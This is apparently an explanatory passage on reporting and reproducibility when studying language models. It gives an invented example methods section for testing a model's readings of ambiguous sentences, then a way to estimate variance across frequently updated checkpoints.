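Suppose a psycholinguist wants to check a published claim that GPT-5.5 prefers the same readings of ambiguous sentences as people do. Her methods section might include the following, with invented details:

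> We tested OpenAI's `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, the snapshot used in the original paper. From November 2 to November 15, 2026, we sent it 100 ambiguous sentences through the API, 20 times each, each time in a new conversation. We spread the requests evenly over all hours of the day, set no system prompt and left the sampling settings at their defaults. Our supplement contains the exact prompts, our code and all 2,000 answers, with the time of each answer, the model name that the API returned and any configuration code. As a baseline, we gave the same sentences to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which we downloaded on October 30, 2026 and ran in bfloat16 on one H200 chip. The supplement gives its commit identifier, file hashes, software versions and sampling settings, and we have kept a copy of the weights. We could not verify that OpenAI's weights, filters or serving software stayed the same. Our results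 describe this snapshot as OpenAI served it during those two weeks, not ChatGPT or later models.

Without the last paragraph, readers may mistake a result from the API for one about ChatGPT, which can have different weights and instructions. Later researchers can use the saved answers to compare versions sentence by sentence.

### When the weights change every few hours

If the company replaced the weights every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, there would be no single version to name. Two weeks could include 67 checkpoints. Each checkpoint would supply about 30 of the 2,000 answers, based on a different set of sentences.

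A better design would send all 100 sentences to every checkpoint once, for 6,700 answers. The company would need to return a checkpoint identifier with each answer, and the researcher would save it. If the identifier changed partway through the sentences, she would start again. Without identifiers, she could record only the time of each answer and might mix two versions without knowing it.

She could then estimate how much the versions differ. If s² is the variance of the checkpoints' scores, p is their average score and n is the number of sentences, then

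variance between versions ≥ s² − p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the most variance that random sampling would add if the answers were independent. Suppose the checkpoints average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The variance between versions is then at least 0.06² − 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0020, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With only 67 checkpoints, this estimate needs a margin of error. She should also plot the scores in order, because a steady decline from 90% to 70% would have the same average as random movement around 80%.

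Her claim would then be about the series: "Across the 67 checkpoints deployed from November 2 to November 15, the model chose the preferred reading 80% of the time on average, and the versions differed by about 4.5 points." Since each checkpoint continues from the one before, the 67 are not independent samples of what the company might deploy next year. Another researcher probably couldn't rerun any of them, but could collect a new series and compare its average, spread and trend with those of the old one.
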